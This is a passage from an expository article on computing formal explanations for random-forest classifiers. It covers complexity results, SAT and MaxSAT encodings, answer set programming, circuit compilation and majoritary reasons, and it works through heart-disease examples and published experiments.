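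The forest has 2n − 1 trees, so a majority is n votes. If at least one term is true, class 1 gets at least one vote on top of its n − 1 automatic votes, so it wins. If no term is true, class 1 gets only the n − 1 automatic votes and loses. The forest therefore outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true.

The formula for heart disease, (x1 and x3) or (not x2 and x3 and w), has two terms. The translation gives a new forest of three trees that agrees with the original one on every patient:

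| Patient | Tree for "x1 and x3" | Tree for "not x2 and x3 and w" | Constant tree | Votes for Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| P | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| P with clear arteries | No | No | Yes | 1 |

Deciding whether a formula of this form is true of every input is coNP-complete, and a fast test for sufficiency would let us decide it quickly. We could translate any such formula into a forest and run the forest on an arbitrary input. If the output is 0, the formula is not always true. If the output is 1, we test whether the empty set is sufficient for that prediction, which it is exactly when the formula is always true.

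Finding an abductive explanation (AXp) is hard for the same reason, even if any AXp will do. An AXp is empty exactly when the forest assigns every instance the same class, so finding a single AXp is enough to tell whether it does. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) trace many of their hardness results in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* to the question of whether a model classifies all examples alike.

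### Recognising an AXp

To check that {x1, x3} is an AXp for P, we have to confirm that the set is sufficient, which is a coNP question. We also have to confirm that it stops being sufficient if we remove either feature, which is an NP question because one counterexample per feature proves it. Earlier, we used two patients as counterexamples to show that neither feature is sufficient alone, but they don't prove that the two features together are sufficient. Recognising an AXp requires both checks, so the problem is in DP.

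Izza and Marques-Silva prove that recognising an AXp of a random forest is DP-complete. They translate a Boolean formula into a forest so that a set of conditions guarantees that the formula is true exactly when it guarantees that the forest outputs 1. The formula and the forest therefore have the same prime implicants, and each prime implicant is an AXp for any input that satisfies it. Earlier work had shown that recognising a prime implicant of such a formula is DP-complete, so recognising an AXp is at least as hard.

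The deletion procedure finds one AXp using one sufficiency test per feature, so for 13 features we have to answer at most 13 coNP questions.

### Smallest explanations

Finding a smallest AXp is harder still. The question is whether some set of at most k features keeps the prediction the same under every completion. Checking even one candidate set is coNP-complete. Audemard and colleagues stated that the full question is Σ₂P-complete for forests. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) found a gap in that proof and gave a new proof of the same result in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*. For a single tree, where sufficiency is easy to check, the question is only NP-complete.

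A smallest contrastive explanation (CXp) is a smallest set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. Deciding whether there is such a set with at most k features is NP-complete for random forests. The problem is in NP because, given a changed input, we can quickly check that it differs in at most k features and that the forest's prediction changes.

| Task | One tree | Forest |
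|---|---|---|
| Test whether a set is sufficient | P | coNP-complete |
| Test whether a set is a weak CXp | P | NP-complete |
| Recognise an AXp | P | DP-complete |
| Find one AXp | P | coNP-hard |
| Find one CXp | P | NP-hard |
| Decide whether a CXp has at most k features | P | NP-complete |
| Decide whether an AXp has at most k features | NP-complete | Σ₂P-complete |
| Count the completions that keep the prediction | P | #P-complete |

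Bassan and colleagues say their results also cover forests that weight votes or average probabilities. They also show that computing exact Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP scores, is #P-hard for a forest's final class. (#P is the class of problems that count solutions instead of asking whether one exists.) Scoring features instead of looking for sufficient sets therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty.

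Small CXps are easier to find than the table suggests. With yes/no features, every feature in a CXp has to flip, so Ordyniak and colleagues point out that we can flip each set of at most k features and run the forest. With 50 features, that takes 1,275 runs for k = 2 and more than ten billion for k = 10. Since one or two changes were often enough in Ji and Darwiche's forests, this crude search may do well in practice. This search has no counterpart for AXps, because even deciding whether the empty set is an AXp is coNP-hard.

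### Fewer trees or smaller trees

Making the trees smaller doesn't generally make a forest easier to explain. The formulas in the translation stay hard even if each term has only three conditions, and the tree for such a term has only four leaves. Bassan and colleagues prove that all the forest problems they study remain hard when the trees have constant size.

Limiting the number of trees does help, because we can test sufficiency by going through every combination of one leaf per tree. For each combination, we check whether the conditions on the paths to those leaves are compatible with each other and with the fixed features. If they are, we count the votes. Three trees with four leaves each give 4³ = 64 combinations. The heart-disease forest, whose trees have three, three and four leaves, has 36, of which only 11 can belong to a patient. But a hundred trees with four leaves each give 4¹⁰⁰,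 or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

Choosing one leaf from each of k trees with m leaves gives mᵏ combinations. This number is polynomial in m when k is fixed, and Bassan and colleagues conclude that finding one AXp, finding a smallest CXp and counting completions then take polynomial time too. Finding a smallest AXp remains NP-hard, since it is NP-hard even for one tree. Fixing the number of trees still makes it easier, because we can list all the CXps in polynomial time and then look for a smallest set that contains at least one feature from each. This takes a single NP search, with no further coNP test.

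One recommendation is to use a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each give a billion combinations of leaves, which a computer can work through. Using fewer trees probably reduces accuracy, though, since the strength of Breiman's forests came from combining many different trees.

The weak point of this method is the exponent k. With yes/no features, a combination of leaves is possible exactly when every two of them are compatible, so a counterexample resembles a group of mutual friends with one member from each tree. Researchers conjecture that any algorithm for finding k mutual friends must have an exponent that grows with k (formally, FPT ≠ W[1]). If they are right, the same is true of testing sufficiency in a forest of k trees. The exponent stops growing if we also limit the number of leaves in each tree. Ordyniak and colleagues show that limiting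 the leaves of the rarer class is enough, so a tree with a thousand leaves for No and three for Yes counts as small.

A sharper bound for groups of friends relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, needs time 2ᶜⁿ for n variables and some constant c > 0. Under this hypothesis, the exponent must grow in proportion to k, so trying all the groups is close to the best possible method. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true, but the bound no longer has a proof. The conjecture FPT ≠ W[1] has also lost some support, because the hypothesis implied it.

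The completeness results in the table are unaffected because they never assumed the hypothesis. The new algorithm doesn't speed up explanations either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer can hold.

### One patient or all patients

As we saw, it is hard to find a minimal delta-sufficient set for a single prediction, or even one close to the smallest size. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues prove the same for the contrastive version, where the task is to find a set of features such that redrawing their values at random changes a forest's prediction with at least a given probability.

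The contrastive problem becomes much easier to approximate if we average over all patients. Each feature then raises the average by less as the set grows, so a simple algorithm that repeatedly adds the feature that raises the average most finds a set close in size to the smallest one. When the features are independent, the ratio between the two sizes grows at most with the logarithm of the number of examples.

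When we average the precision of sufficient sets, features instead reinforce one another. In the heart-disease forest, with all 16 kinds of patient equally likely, fixing the arteries raises the average precision by 7 percentage points on its own, but by 14 points if chest pain is already fixed. The same algorithm still has a guarantee, but it is weaker and depends on how strongly the features reinforce each other.

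### Worst cases and trained forests

Completeness results concern the worst case. They imply that some forests are hard to explain if P ≠ NP, but these may not include the forests people train. In Izza and Marques-Silva's translation, almost half the trees give the same output for every patient, and each of the others checks one arbitrary term. No ordinary training algorithm would produce such a forest. The trees in an ordinary forest are trained on overlapping samples of the same data, so they often agree, and a lopsided vote probably makes many sufficiency tests easy.

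The number of leaf combinations is also a poor guide to difficulty. The 100-tree heart disease forest described earlier has about 20 leaves per tree, which gives roughly 10¹³⁰ combinations. If its 13 features were yes/no facts, though, there would be only 8,192 possible patients, and a computer could check every one. Izza and Marques-Silva could usually explain a prediction by forests of this size in a fraction of a second.

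Unless P = NP, no method will be fast on every forest, so software for explaining forests needs a time limit and a fallback for when it runs out. The complexity results also lead us to expect that smallest AXps will be harder to compute than ordinary ones, and Audemard and colleagues did find them too demanding in experiments. But we can't predict from a complexity class how long a particular forest will take. Leaf enumeration for three trees takes polynomial time, yet with 10,000 leaves in each tree there are still a trillion combinations to consider.

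## How do solvers compute explanations for real forests?

A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. To use one on a forest, Izza and Marques-Silva write a formula whose solutions are counterexamples, inputs that match the instance on the chosen features but get another class. The chosen features are insufficient if the solver finds a counterexample and sufficient if it proves that none exists. This proof covers every possible input, although the solver never lists them.

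### From a forest to a formula

Suppose we want to test whether {x1, x3} is sufficient for patient P, who has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. We build the formula in four steps.

1. We introduce a true/false variable for each yes/no feature and for each interval of a numerical feature. Weight has one cut-off, so it has two intervals, "above 75" (w) and "at most 75", and exactly one of them must be true.
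2. We write one implication for each path, as in the table below, and require each tree to have exactly one vote.
3. We require the forest not to output Yes, which means that at least two of the three trees vote No.
4. We fix the chosen features at P's values, so x1 and x3 are true.

| Tree | Paths that force a No | Paths that force a Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not x1; x1 and not x3 | x1 and x3 |
| 2 | x2; not x2 and not w | not x2 and w |
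| 3 | x2 and not x1; not x2 and not x3 | x2 and x1; not x2 and x3 |

With x1 and x3 true, Tree 1 must vote Yes, so the forest can predict No only if Trees 2 and 3 both vote No. But Tree 3 votes Yes whether circulation is good (because the arteries are blocked) or poor (because there is chest pain). The formula therefore has no solution, and {x1, x3} is sufficient. If we fix only x3, the solver can return a patient with clear arteries and good circulation, which proves that chest pain alone is not sufficient.

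SAT solvers normally require a formula made of clauses, each of which joins variables or their negations with "or". The rule that Tree 1 votes Yes if x1 and x3 are true becomes "not x1, or not x3, or Tree 1 votes Yes". Requiring at least two No votes from three trees takes three clauses, one for each pair of trees, stating that at least one of the pair votes No. Requiring at least 50 No votes from 100 trees this way would take about 10²⁹ clauses, so Izza and Marques-Silva use helper variables to encode the count.

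The intervals prevent the solver from considering impossible patients. If some trees also tested weight at 90, there would be three intervals, and "above 75" would be true exactly when the weight is between 75 and 90 or above 90. The solver could never treat a weight as above 90 but not above 75.

With more than two classes, a counterexample needs only one rival class that beats the predicted class. With 26 classes, comparing the predicted class with each rival separately would take 25 vote counts. Izza and Marques-Silva instead add variables that let the solver choose the rival. This requires only two counts, one for rivals that win a tie against the predicted class and one for rivals that lose one.

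### Explanations as contradictions

In the formula, the paths and the vote count are hard constraints, which must always hold, while the instance's feature values are soft constraints, which we can drop. If we keep all the feature values, the formula has no solution, because the forest can't give the instance a class other than the one it predicts.

A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a set of soft constraints that contradicts the hard ones, but no longer does if we remove any member. A minimal correction set (MCS) is a set of soft constraints whose removal makes the formula satisfiable, when removing only some of them would not. Here, an MUS is an abductive explanation (AXp) and an MCS is a contrastive explanation (CXp).

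Patient Q, who differs from P only in weighing 80, has the soft constraints x1, not x2, x3 and w. x1 and x3 alone cause a contradiction, so {x1, x3} is an MUS. Dropping x3 alone removes the contradiction, because the forest predicts No for Q without chest pain, so {x3} is an MCS.

Programs for finding such subsets existed long before anyone used them to explain classifiers, and they work on forests without changes. The simplest is the deletion procedure described earlier, which calls the solver once per feature.

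### Listing every explanation

Izza and Marques-Silva point to MARCO for listing all the AXps and CXps. This algorithm alternates between the two kinds and tracks which feature sets are still open, meaning that nothing found so far determines whether they are sufficient. In each round, it picks an open set and uses the solver to check whether that set is sufficient.

If the candidate feature set is sufficient, the algorithm deletes features until an AXp remains, then excludes every set that contains this AXp. If the candidate set is insufficient, the algorithm adds features as long as the set stays insufficient. The features left out form a CXp, and the algorithm then considers only sets that include at least one of them. The search ends when no sets are left to consider.

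For Q, picking a smallest open set each time can give this run:

| Set picked | Sufficient? | Explanation found |
|---|---|---|
| No features | No | CXp {x3} |
| {x3} | No | CXp {x1, w} |
| {x3, w} | No | CXp {x1, x2} |
| {x1, x3} | Yes | AXp {x1, x3} |
| {x2, x3, w} | Yes | AXp {x2, x3, w} |

For example, in the second round the algorithm can add circulation to {x3}, but then adding either arteries or weight would make the set sufficient, so those two features form a CXp.

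Because this run always picks a smallest open set, the first AXp it finds is a smallest AXp. Until then, a set is open exactly when it shares a feature with every CXp found so far, so each round computes a smallest hitting set. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes this hitting-set optimisation as the standard way to find smallest AXps. The search can take many rounds, since a forest may have hundreds of CXps for one prediction. But we can stop an enumeration at any time and keep the explanations it has already found.

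### How fast the solver is

Izza and Marques-Silva tested their encoding on 32 data sets with 4 to 64 features. Each forest had 100 trees with a maximum depth between 3 and 8, and they ran the experiment on an ordinary laptop. The table gives the results for six of the data sets, with times in seconds for one AXp:

| Data set | Features | Classes | Clauses | Average time | Longest time | Anchor's average |
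|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 2 | 11,963 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 2 | 14,406 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 12.43 |
| Sonar | 60 | 2 | 20,537 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 23.02 |
| Vowel | 13 | 11 | 88,696 | 1.15 | 4.52 | 1.67 |
| Letter | 16 | 26 | 68,148 | 1.61 | 6.91 | 2.48 |
| Karhunen | 64 | 10 | 70,224 | 2.78 | 14.64 | 28.15 |

The average was below one second for every data set except the last three in the table. Many classes seem to slow the solver more than many features do. The sonar data have more than four times as many features as the vowel data but only two classes, and their explanations took less than a tenth as long to compute.

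The solver was faster than Anchor on 8,438 of 8,746 predictions, and Anchor took about 14 times as long on average. Anchor doesn't use the forest's internal structure, so it has to run the forest on many sampled inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva compared only speed, not how often Anchor's explanations fail or whether people find one kind of explanation more useful than the other.

Their counts of solver calls also show how long the explanations are. In a deletion pass, we keep a feature each time the solver finds a counterexample. For the sonar data, this happened 36 times per prediction on average, so a typical AXp contained about 36 of the 60 features. Few people would want to read an explanation that long, although the solver produced it in less than a tenth of a second.

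Tree depth may limit solvers more than these times suggest. By default, scikit-learn keeps splitting until each leaf holds training examples of only one class, which can produce far deeper trees than those in the experiment. In *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva report that SAT-based methods often fail to scale as trees become deeper and more numerous. They turn instead to rule ensembles, which have a simpler structure.

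### When the forest averages probabilities

The encoding counts votes, so its proofs hold for forests that count votes. As we saw, scikit-learn averages the trees' probabilities instead. Suppose the leaves of the heart-disease forest contain mixed training examples, and that the trees give these probabilities of heart disease to P and to a patient who differs from P only in having good circulation:

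| Circulation | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Counted votes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (P) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes, 2 to 1 | 0.60, so Yes |
| Good | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes, 2 to 1 | 0.47, so No |

Both rules predict Yes for P, so checking that prediction wouldn't reveal a problem. But the proof that blocked arteries and chest pain are sufficient fails under averaging, because good circulation would change the prediction to No.

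This may be rare in practice. Kalman and Moscovich (2026), in *Optimal Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers*, trained 30 scikit-learn forests with default settings on each of 27 data sets. Counting votes instead of averaging changed none of the forests' predictions. On 26 of the data sets, at least 99 percent of the individual trees' outputs were exactly 0 or 1. On the remaining one, about sepsis, only 13 percent were exactly 0 or 1, but most of the others were close.

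These results are less reassuring for proofs, because Kalman and Moscovich compared predictions on real examples, while a sufficient set has to guarantee the prediction for every matching input. They also used the default settings, under which most leaves are pure. The forests in the SAT experiments had limited depth, and shallow trees are more likely to have mixed leaves.

The simplest remedy is to make the deployed forest count votes, as Kalman and Moscovich did with their own code. If the forest has to average probabilities, the encoding must include them.

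With two classes, we can turn averaging into a weighted vote. A leaf that gives Yes a probability p above one half votes Yes with weight 2p − 1, and a leaf with p below one half votes No with weight 1 − 2p. For the patient with good circulation, Tree 1 adds 0.4 to Yes, Tree 3 adds 0.2 to Yes, and Tree 2 adds 0.8 to No, so No wins by 0.2. (Using the larger probability itself as the weight would be wrong. Yes would get 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 and No only 0.9.)

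With more than two classes, we can replace each tree with one copy per class, whose leaves add that class's probability. Bassan and colleagues also convert averaged votes to weighted ones in their hardness proofs.

### MaxSAT and weighted votes

SAT solvers are not well suited to adding up weights. Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022) point out in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* that earlier methods for boosted trees stated the prediction as a constraint on a weighted sum, which slowed the solver down. They instead use a MaxSAT solver, which finds, among the solutions that satisfy all the hard constraints, one with the greatest total weight of satisfied soft constraints.

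The solver then determines the winning class by optimization instead of with a constraint. It fixes the chosen features and finds the largest lead a rival class could have over the predicted class. If no rival can get ahead, the features are sufficient. In the averaging example, No can still lead by up to 0.2 when blocked arteries and chest pain are fixed, so those two features are not sufficient.

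Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, give an example in which boosted trees trained on the Iris flower data predict the species Setosa for a flower with a petal length of 1.4. If only the petal length is fixed, Setosa's total stays at 0.723, Versicolor's is at most 0.361 + 0.280 = 0.641, and Virginica's stays at −0.416. Petal length is therefore sufficient for the prediction, and it is the only AXp for this flower.

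In their experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues found that MaxSAT performed as well as or better than earlier methods based on automated reasoning. Izza and colleagues extend the MaxSAT approach to random forests with weighted votes, including those trained in scikit-learn. They describe forests that count votes, forests that weight votes, and boosted trees in the same form, and also use MaxSAT to find smallest AXps.

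A MaxSAT solver can also find the nearest counterfactual example, the most similar input that gets another class. Khouna describes a method by Raevskaya and Lehtonen for forests that count votes, and extends it to forests that average. The hard constraints require the new input to be possible and to get the target class. The soft constraints reward keeping each feature on the same side of every cut-off as in the original input, so the solver crosses cut-offs only as needed to reach the target class.

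### Answer set programming

Takemura and colleagues use answer set programming, in which the user describes a problem as logical rules and a solver finds the solutions that satisfy them. Their program lists the nodes and leaves of each tree as facts. One rule lets the solver flip any of the instance's conditions, other rules determine the resulting path through each tree, and a final rule rejects any solution in which too few trees change their vote. The program for contrastive explanations takes fewer than 20 lines, which makes it easy to add preferences or constraints.

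They compared it with PyXAI, which uses SAT-based methods, on 20 data sets. The forests had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 6, and each program had 100 seconds per instance. The table shows how often each one finished:

| Task | PyXAI | Answer set programming |
|---|---|---|
| Find one AXp | 100% | 57.7% |
| Find one CXp | 60.8% | 100% |
| Find all CXps | 42.6% | 6.4% |

The second row may not be a fair comparison. In PyXAI's *Class ExplainerRF (extends Explainer)*, a documentation page, the only function for contrastive explanations of forests is called "minimal_contrastive_reason". The page uses "minimal" in two ways. In the names of some functions it refers to the smallest size, and in another it means only that no condition can be removed. If it refers to size here, PyXAI was looking for a smallest CXp, while the other program needed only a CXp from which nothing can be removed. (According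 to the same page, finding a smallest AXp is feasible only for small data sets.)

Finding an AXp is harder for the answer-set method because it takes two separate systems, one to prepare the rules and another to extract a minimal unsatisfiable subset. Takemura and colleagues also report that memory use can grow exponentially when the first system writes out every case of each rule. For now, their method suits small forests and people who want to change the definition of an explanation without writing a new algorithm.

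The rules that Takemura and colleagues published for forests also let each condition be true or false independently of the others, so they allow a patient whose weight is above 90 but not above 75. The intervals in Izza and Marques-Silva's encoding rule this out. An AXp that has to cover such impossible patients may contain more conditions than necessary.

### Compiling the forest into a circuit

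A solver has to search again for each new prediction. Ji and Darwiche do most of the computation once, by compiling the forest into a form that makes it easy to derive every explanation of any prediction. This requires a formula for each class that contains only feature variables, so they can't use the SAT formula, which also contains helper variables for the votes.

They build it with a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators. Each comparator takes two inputs and puts the larger one first. For true/false values, the larger of A and B is "A or B" and the smaller is "A and B", so a comparator can sort formulas before their values are known. After sorting, the second output is true exactly when at least two of the inputs are.

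Let A, B and C be the conditions under which Trees 1, 2 and 3 of the heart-disease forest vote Yes. The network needs four inputs, so we add one that is always false. It works in three stages:

1. Comparing A with B gives "A or B" and "A and B". Comparing C with the false input leaves C first.
2. Comparing "A or B" with C gives "A or B or C", which is the first output, and "(A or B) and C".
3. Comparing "(A or B) and C" with "A and B" gives the second output, "((A or B) and C) or (A and B)".

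The second output is true when at least two trees vote Yes, so it is the formula for the class Yes. Replacing A, B and C with the trees' conditions gives a formula equivalent to the earlier one, "(x1 and x3) or (not x2 and x3 and w)". With more than two classes, Ji and Darwiche build a network for each pair of classes to check that one has at least as many votes as the other.

These circuits stay small even with 1,000 trees per forest, where the largest set had 3.8 million nodes and took 324 seconds to build. But deriving explanations from them would be slow, because the same feature can appear in many places. Ji and Darwiche therefore use the network to build decision graphs, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge. A path in these graphs may test a feature again only for values that are still possible at that point.

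From such a graph, we can compute the complete reason, the formula that joins all the AXps with "or", in time proportional to the graph's size. At each test, for every branch that the instance does not take, either the class must be guaranteed there too, or the instance must keep its value for the tested feature.

For example, a decision graph for the heart-disease forest can test chest pain, then arteries, circulation and weight, stopping as soon as the answer is certain. For Q, we work upwards from the last test:

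| Test | Where the branch not taken leads | Reason so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | No | w |
| Circulation | No | not x2 and w |
| Arteries | The circulation test | x1 or (not x2 and w) |
| Chest pain | No | x3 and (x1 or (not x2 and w)) |

The last row is Q's complete reason. Multiplying it out gives Q's two AXps, and rewriting it as parts joined by "and" gives the three CXps. We can also find Q's robustness, the smallest number of features that must change, without listing the CXps. We count 1 for each condition, add the numbers at each "or" and take the smaller one at each "and". The arteries, circulation and weight part gives 1 + 1 = 2, and chest pain gives 1, so the robustness is 1.

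The decision graphs are the expensive part. Ji and Darwiche limited the trees to a depth of 4 and used a server with 256 gigabytes of memory. The table gives average results for six of their 19 data sets. Circuit size, graph size and compilation time are per class, and the last two columns are per prediction:

| Data set | Trees | Circuit nodes | Graph nodes | Compilation time | AXps | Time to list all AXps |
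|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 100 | 8,851 | 119 | 4 s | 1.0 | 0.0001 s |
| Appendicitis | 100 | 2,298 | 310,011 | 2,056 s | 6.4 | 0.01 s |
| Thyroid | 100 | 9,407 | 293,176 | 2,228 s | 3.5 | 0.03 s |
| Wine | 25 | 1,576 | 2,560,011 | 3,155 s | 40.3 | 1.3 s |
| Ionosphere | 16 | 288 | 581,795 | 455 s | 761.0 | 77 s |
| Waveform | 9 | 551 | 341,053 | 156 s | 44.6 | 0.7 s |

The graph is much smaller than the circuit for the Iris data, which have four features, but hundreds or thousands of times larger for most of the other data sets. Ji and Darwiche compiled forests of at least 50 trees for 12 of the 19 data sets, but used only 9 trees for the waveform data. A forest that small loses much of the benefit of averaging out its trees' mistakes.

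The circuits count votes, so the earlier warning applies here. Ji and Darwiche trained their forests in the software package WEKA. According to Kalman and Moscovich, WEKA averages probabilities, as scikit-learn does.

Whether compilation is worthwhile depends on how many explanations we need. Izza and Marques-Silva's solver took 0.07 seconds on average to find one AXp for a forest of 100 trees on the wine data. Ji and Darwiche needed 3,155 seconds to compile one class of a smaller forest. The solver could have explained about 45,000 predictions in that time, although the computers and the forests differed. The solver is the better choice for a hospital that wants one explanation per patient. Compilation makes more sense for an auditor who wants every explanation for many predictions of a forest that will not change, since retraining the forest means compiling it again.

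## Can requiring a majority of trees to agree give a cheaper explanation?

Testing whether a set of features is sufficient for a prediction is hard for a forest but easy for a single tree. Audemard and colleagues use this difference. If a set of features fixes the votes of more than half the trees for the predicted class, those trees outvote the rest on every matching input, so the set is sufficient for the whole forest. We can check this one tree at a time.

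A majoritary reason is a set of features that, when fixed at the instance's values, forces each tree in some majority of the forest to vote for the predicted class. Removing any feature from the set leaves no such majority. The same majority must vote for the class on every input that matches those values, whereas an ordinary sufficient set only requires that each matching input get enough votes, which can come from different trees for different inputs.

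### Dropping features tree by tree

Audemard and colleagues find a majoritary reason using the deletion procedure with a faster test. They put a feature back if removing it leaves fewer than a majority of trees certain to vote for the class.

Take patient R, who has clear arteries, good circulation, no chest pain and a weight of 70. All three trees of the heart-disease forest vote No, so we need at least two to stay certain:

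| Feature we try to remove | Features still fixed | Trees certain to vote No | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2, x3, w | 1 and 2 | Remove x1 |
| x2 | x3, w | 1 and 2 | Remove x2 |
| x3 | w | 2 | Keep x3 |
| w | x3 | 1 | Keep w |

The result is {x3, w}, meaning no chest pain and a weight of at most 75. The weight is redundant because, as we saw, the absence of chest pain is sufficient on its own. The procedure misses this because it never checks whether Trees 2 and 3 can both vote Yes for the same patient.

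R has five majoritary reasons, which are all the pairs of features except circulation and weight. Three pair chest pain with a redundant feature. The other two, {x1, x2} and {x1, w}, are also AXps.

Each test needs no solver and visits every node of the forest at most once, so the running time is proportional to the number of features times the number of nodes. For the 100-tree heart-disease forest described earlier, with 13 features and 3,910 nodes, that is about 51,000 steps.

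### When the majority changes

A smaller forest, with two yes/no features and three trees, shows the difference between the two notions. Tree 1 votes for class 1 if x1 is true, Tree 2 if x2 is true, and Tree 3 if x2 is false. We want to explain the prediction for the instance (1, 1).

| x1 | x2 | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, by 2 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, by 2 to 1 |
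| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, by 2 to 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, by 2 to 1 |

Fixing x1 is enough to guarantee class 1, because Tree 1 then votes for class 1 and so does exactly one of the other two trees. {x1} is the only AXp. But it guarantees only Tree 1's vote, because x1 doesn't determine which other tree agrees. Fixing x2 as well guarantees the votes of Trees 1 and 2, and {x1, x2} is the only majoritary reason.

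So an AXp need not be a majoritary reason, and vice versa. Every majoritary reason guarantees the prediction, so it contains an AXp. An AXp that fixes a majority of trees is a majoritary reason, because any smaller subset that fixed a majority would also be sufficient. The two notions coincide for an instance exactly when all its AXps fix a majority, as they do for patients P and Q.

Audemard and colleagues give the example of a forest that recognises Cattleya orchids by four features: fragrance, number of leaves, flower size and growth habit. For one Cattleya, fragrance and growth habit form an AXp but not a majoritary reason. These two features guarantee the vote of only one tree, but at least one of the other two trees always agrees with it. An early draft of the paper stated that every AXp is a majoritary reason. This example contradicts that claim, and the published version drops it.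 The published version still describes a majoritary reason as a prime implicant of at least one of the trees, which is not always true. In the three-tree forest, {x1, x2} is not a prime implicant of Tree 1 or Tree 2, since each needs only one of the two features.

The redundancy can be as large as we like. Suppose Tree 2 votes 1 only if all of x2 to x20 are true, and Tree 3 always votes the opposite of Tree 2. The forest's output still depends only on x1. But for an instance with all 20 features true, the only majoritary reason contains all 20. Audemard and colleagues prove that forests with three or more trees can have such gaps.

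Some predictions have no majoritary reason. If ties go to class 0, a forest can predict class 0 with only half its trees voting for it, and then no set of the instance's features can make more than half the trees vote for it. With more than two classes, the winner may also lack a majority, for example with four votes out of ten. A majoritary reason guarantees the prediction regardless of how ties are broken, provided the forest counts votes instead of averaging probabilities.

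### Finding a smallest one

The greedy procedure may stop at a majoritary reason that is longer than necessary. Deciding whether a majoritary reason with at most k features exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because we can quickly check a proposed set tree by tree, and it is hard even for a forest with one tree, where majoritary reasons and AXps are the same. The corresponding problem for AXps of a forest is Σ₂P-complete, so finding a smallest majoritary reason is probably easier.

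Audemard and colleagues hand this search to a MaxSAT solver. The solver chooses which features to keep and which trees to count towards the majority. If it counts a tree, then for every path in that tree that leads to another class, it must keep at least one feature whose value rules the path out. For patient R, the hard constraints are:

- If we count Tree 1, keep x1 or x3.
- If we count Tree 2, keep x2 or w.
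- If we count Tree 3, keep x1, and also keep x2 or x3.
- Count at least two trees.

Each soft constraint is satisfied by dropping one feature, so the best solution keeps as few features as possible. Giving the constraints different weights would favour some features over others. No single feature satisfies the hard constraints for R, so a smallest majoritary reason has two features, while the smallest AXp has one.

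Any solution of the hard constraints gives a sufficient set, even if it isn't the best one. We can therefore stop the solver at any time and use the shortest set it has found.

### Are majoritary reasons shorter in practice?

Audemard and colleagues compared the different kinds of explanation on 15 data sets with two classes. For each data set, they trained ten forests with a maximum depth of 8 and explained 250 predictions, 25 from each forest, with a limit of 600 seconds per explanation. Within that limit, the solver found a smallest AXp for only 10 instances, all from the COMPAS data.

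Surprisingly, the majoritary reasons were slightly shorter than the AXps on most data sets. Every majoritary reason contains an AXp that is at least as short, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers searched. For each instance, they ran the greedy procedure in 50 random orders and kept the shortest result. They compared this with a single AXp from a program that doesn't try to keep the explanation short. They say so themselves, and present the repetition as a way to take advantage of how little computation the greedy procedure needs.

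The shortest of 50 attempts can easily be that much shorter than a typical one. If lengths were normally distributed across orders with a standard deviation of two conditions, the shortest of 50 would on average be about four and a half conditions below the mean. A fair comparison would also take the shortest of 50 AXps computed from random orders, but the paper doesn't report this. The experiment therefore shows that many quick attempts can produce a shorter explanation than one slow attempt, but not that requiring a fixed majority makes explanations shorter.

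We can also combine the two approaches by taking the shortest majoritary reason and running the ordinary deletion procedure on it, using a SAT solver for the sufficiency tests. The result is an AXp that is never longer than the majoritary reason. For R, this takes two tests and reduces {x3, w} to {x3}. If the solver runs out of time partway through, the remaining features are still sufficient.

The paper reports three of the data sets in detail:

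| Data set | What the forest predicts | Features | Trees | Smallest majoritary reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | Whether a student gets a job | 13 | 25 | Found within the limit |
| Gisette | Handwritten 4 or 9 | 5,000 | 85 | Not found |
| Dorothea | Whether a molecule binds to a target | 100,000 | 71 | Not found |

For the two larger data sets, stopping the MaxSAT solver after ten seconds already gave explanations that could be much shorter than the AXps. But on Gisette, both the AXps and the majoritary reasons had roughly 250 to 330 conditions, which is too many for a person to read.

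These lengths count conditions, so they can exaggerate how much there is to read when several conditions concern the same feature. PyXAI's documentation page *Majoritary Reasons* explains a prediction about a defendant in the COMPAS data with eight conditions that involve only five of the 11 original features. The library runs the greedy procedure 50 times by default, and in this example the result was as short as the smallest majoritary reason. In a newer version of the page, with a retrained forest, the greedy result has 11 conditions and the smallest majoritary reason has ten.

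The greedy procedure's speed advantage is clearest in the worst case, where finding an AXp may take exponential time. On ordinary forests the time saved may not matter much, since Izza and Marques-Silva's solver usually took well under a second.

### Fixing more than a majority

We could also require more agreement than the prediction needs. *Computing Improved Explanations for Random Forests* (Bounia and Setitra, 2025) defines a k-majoritary reason as a minimal set of features that fixes the votes of at least k trees, where k ranges from a bare majority to the number of trees that voted for the winning class.

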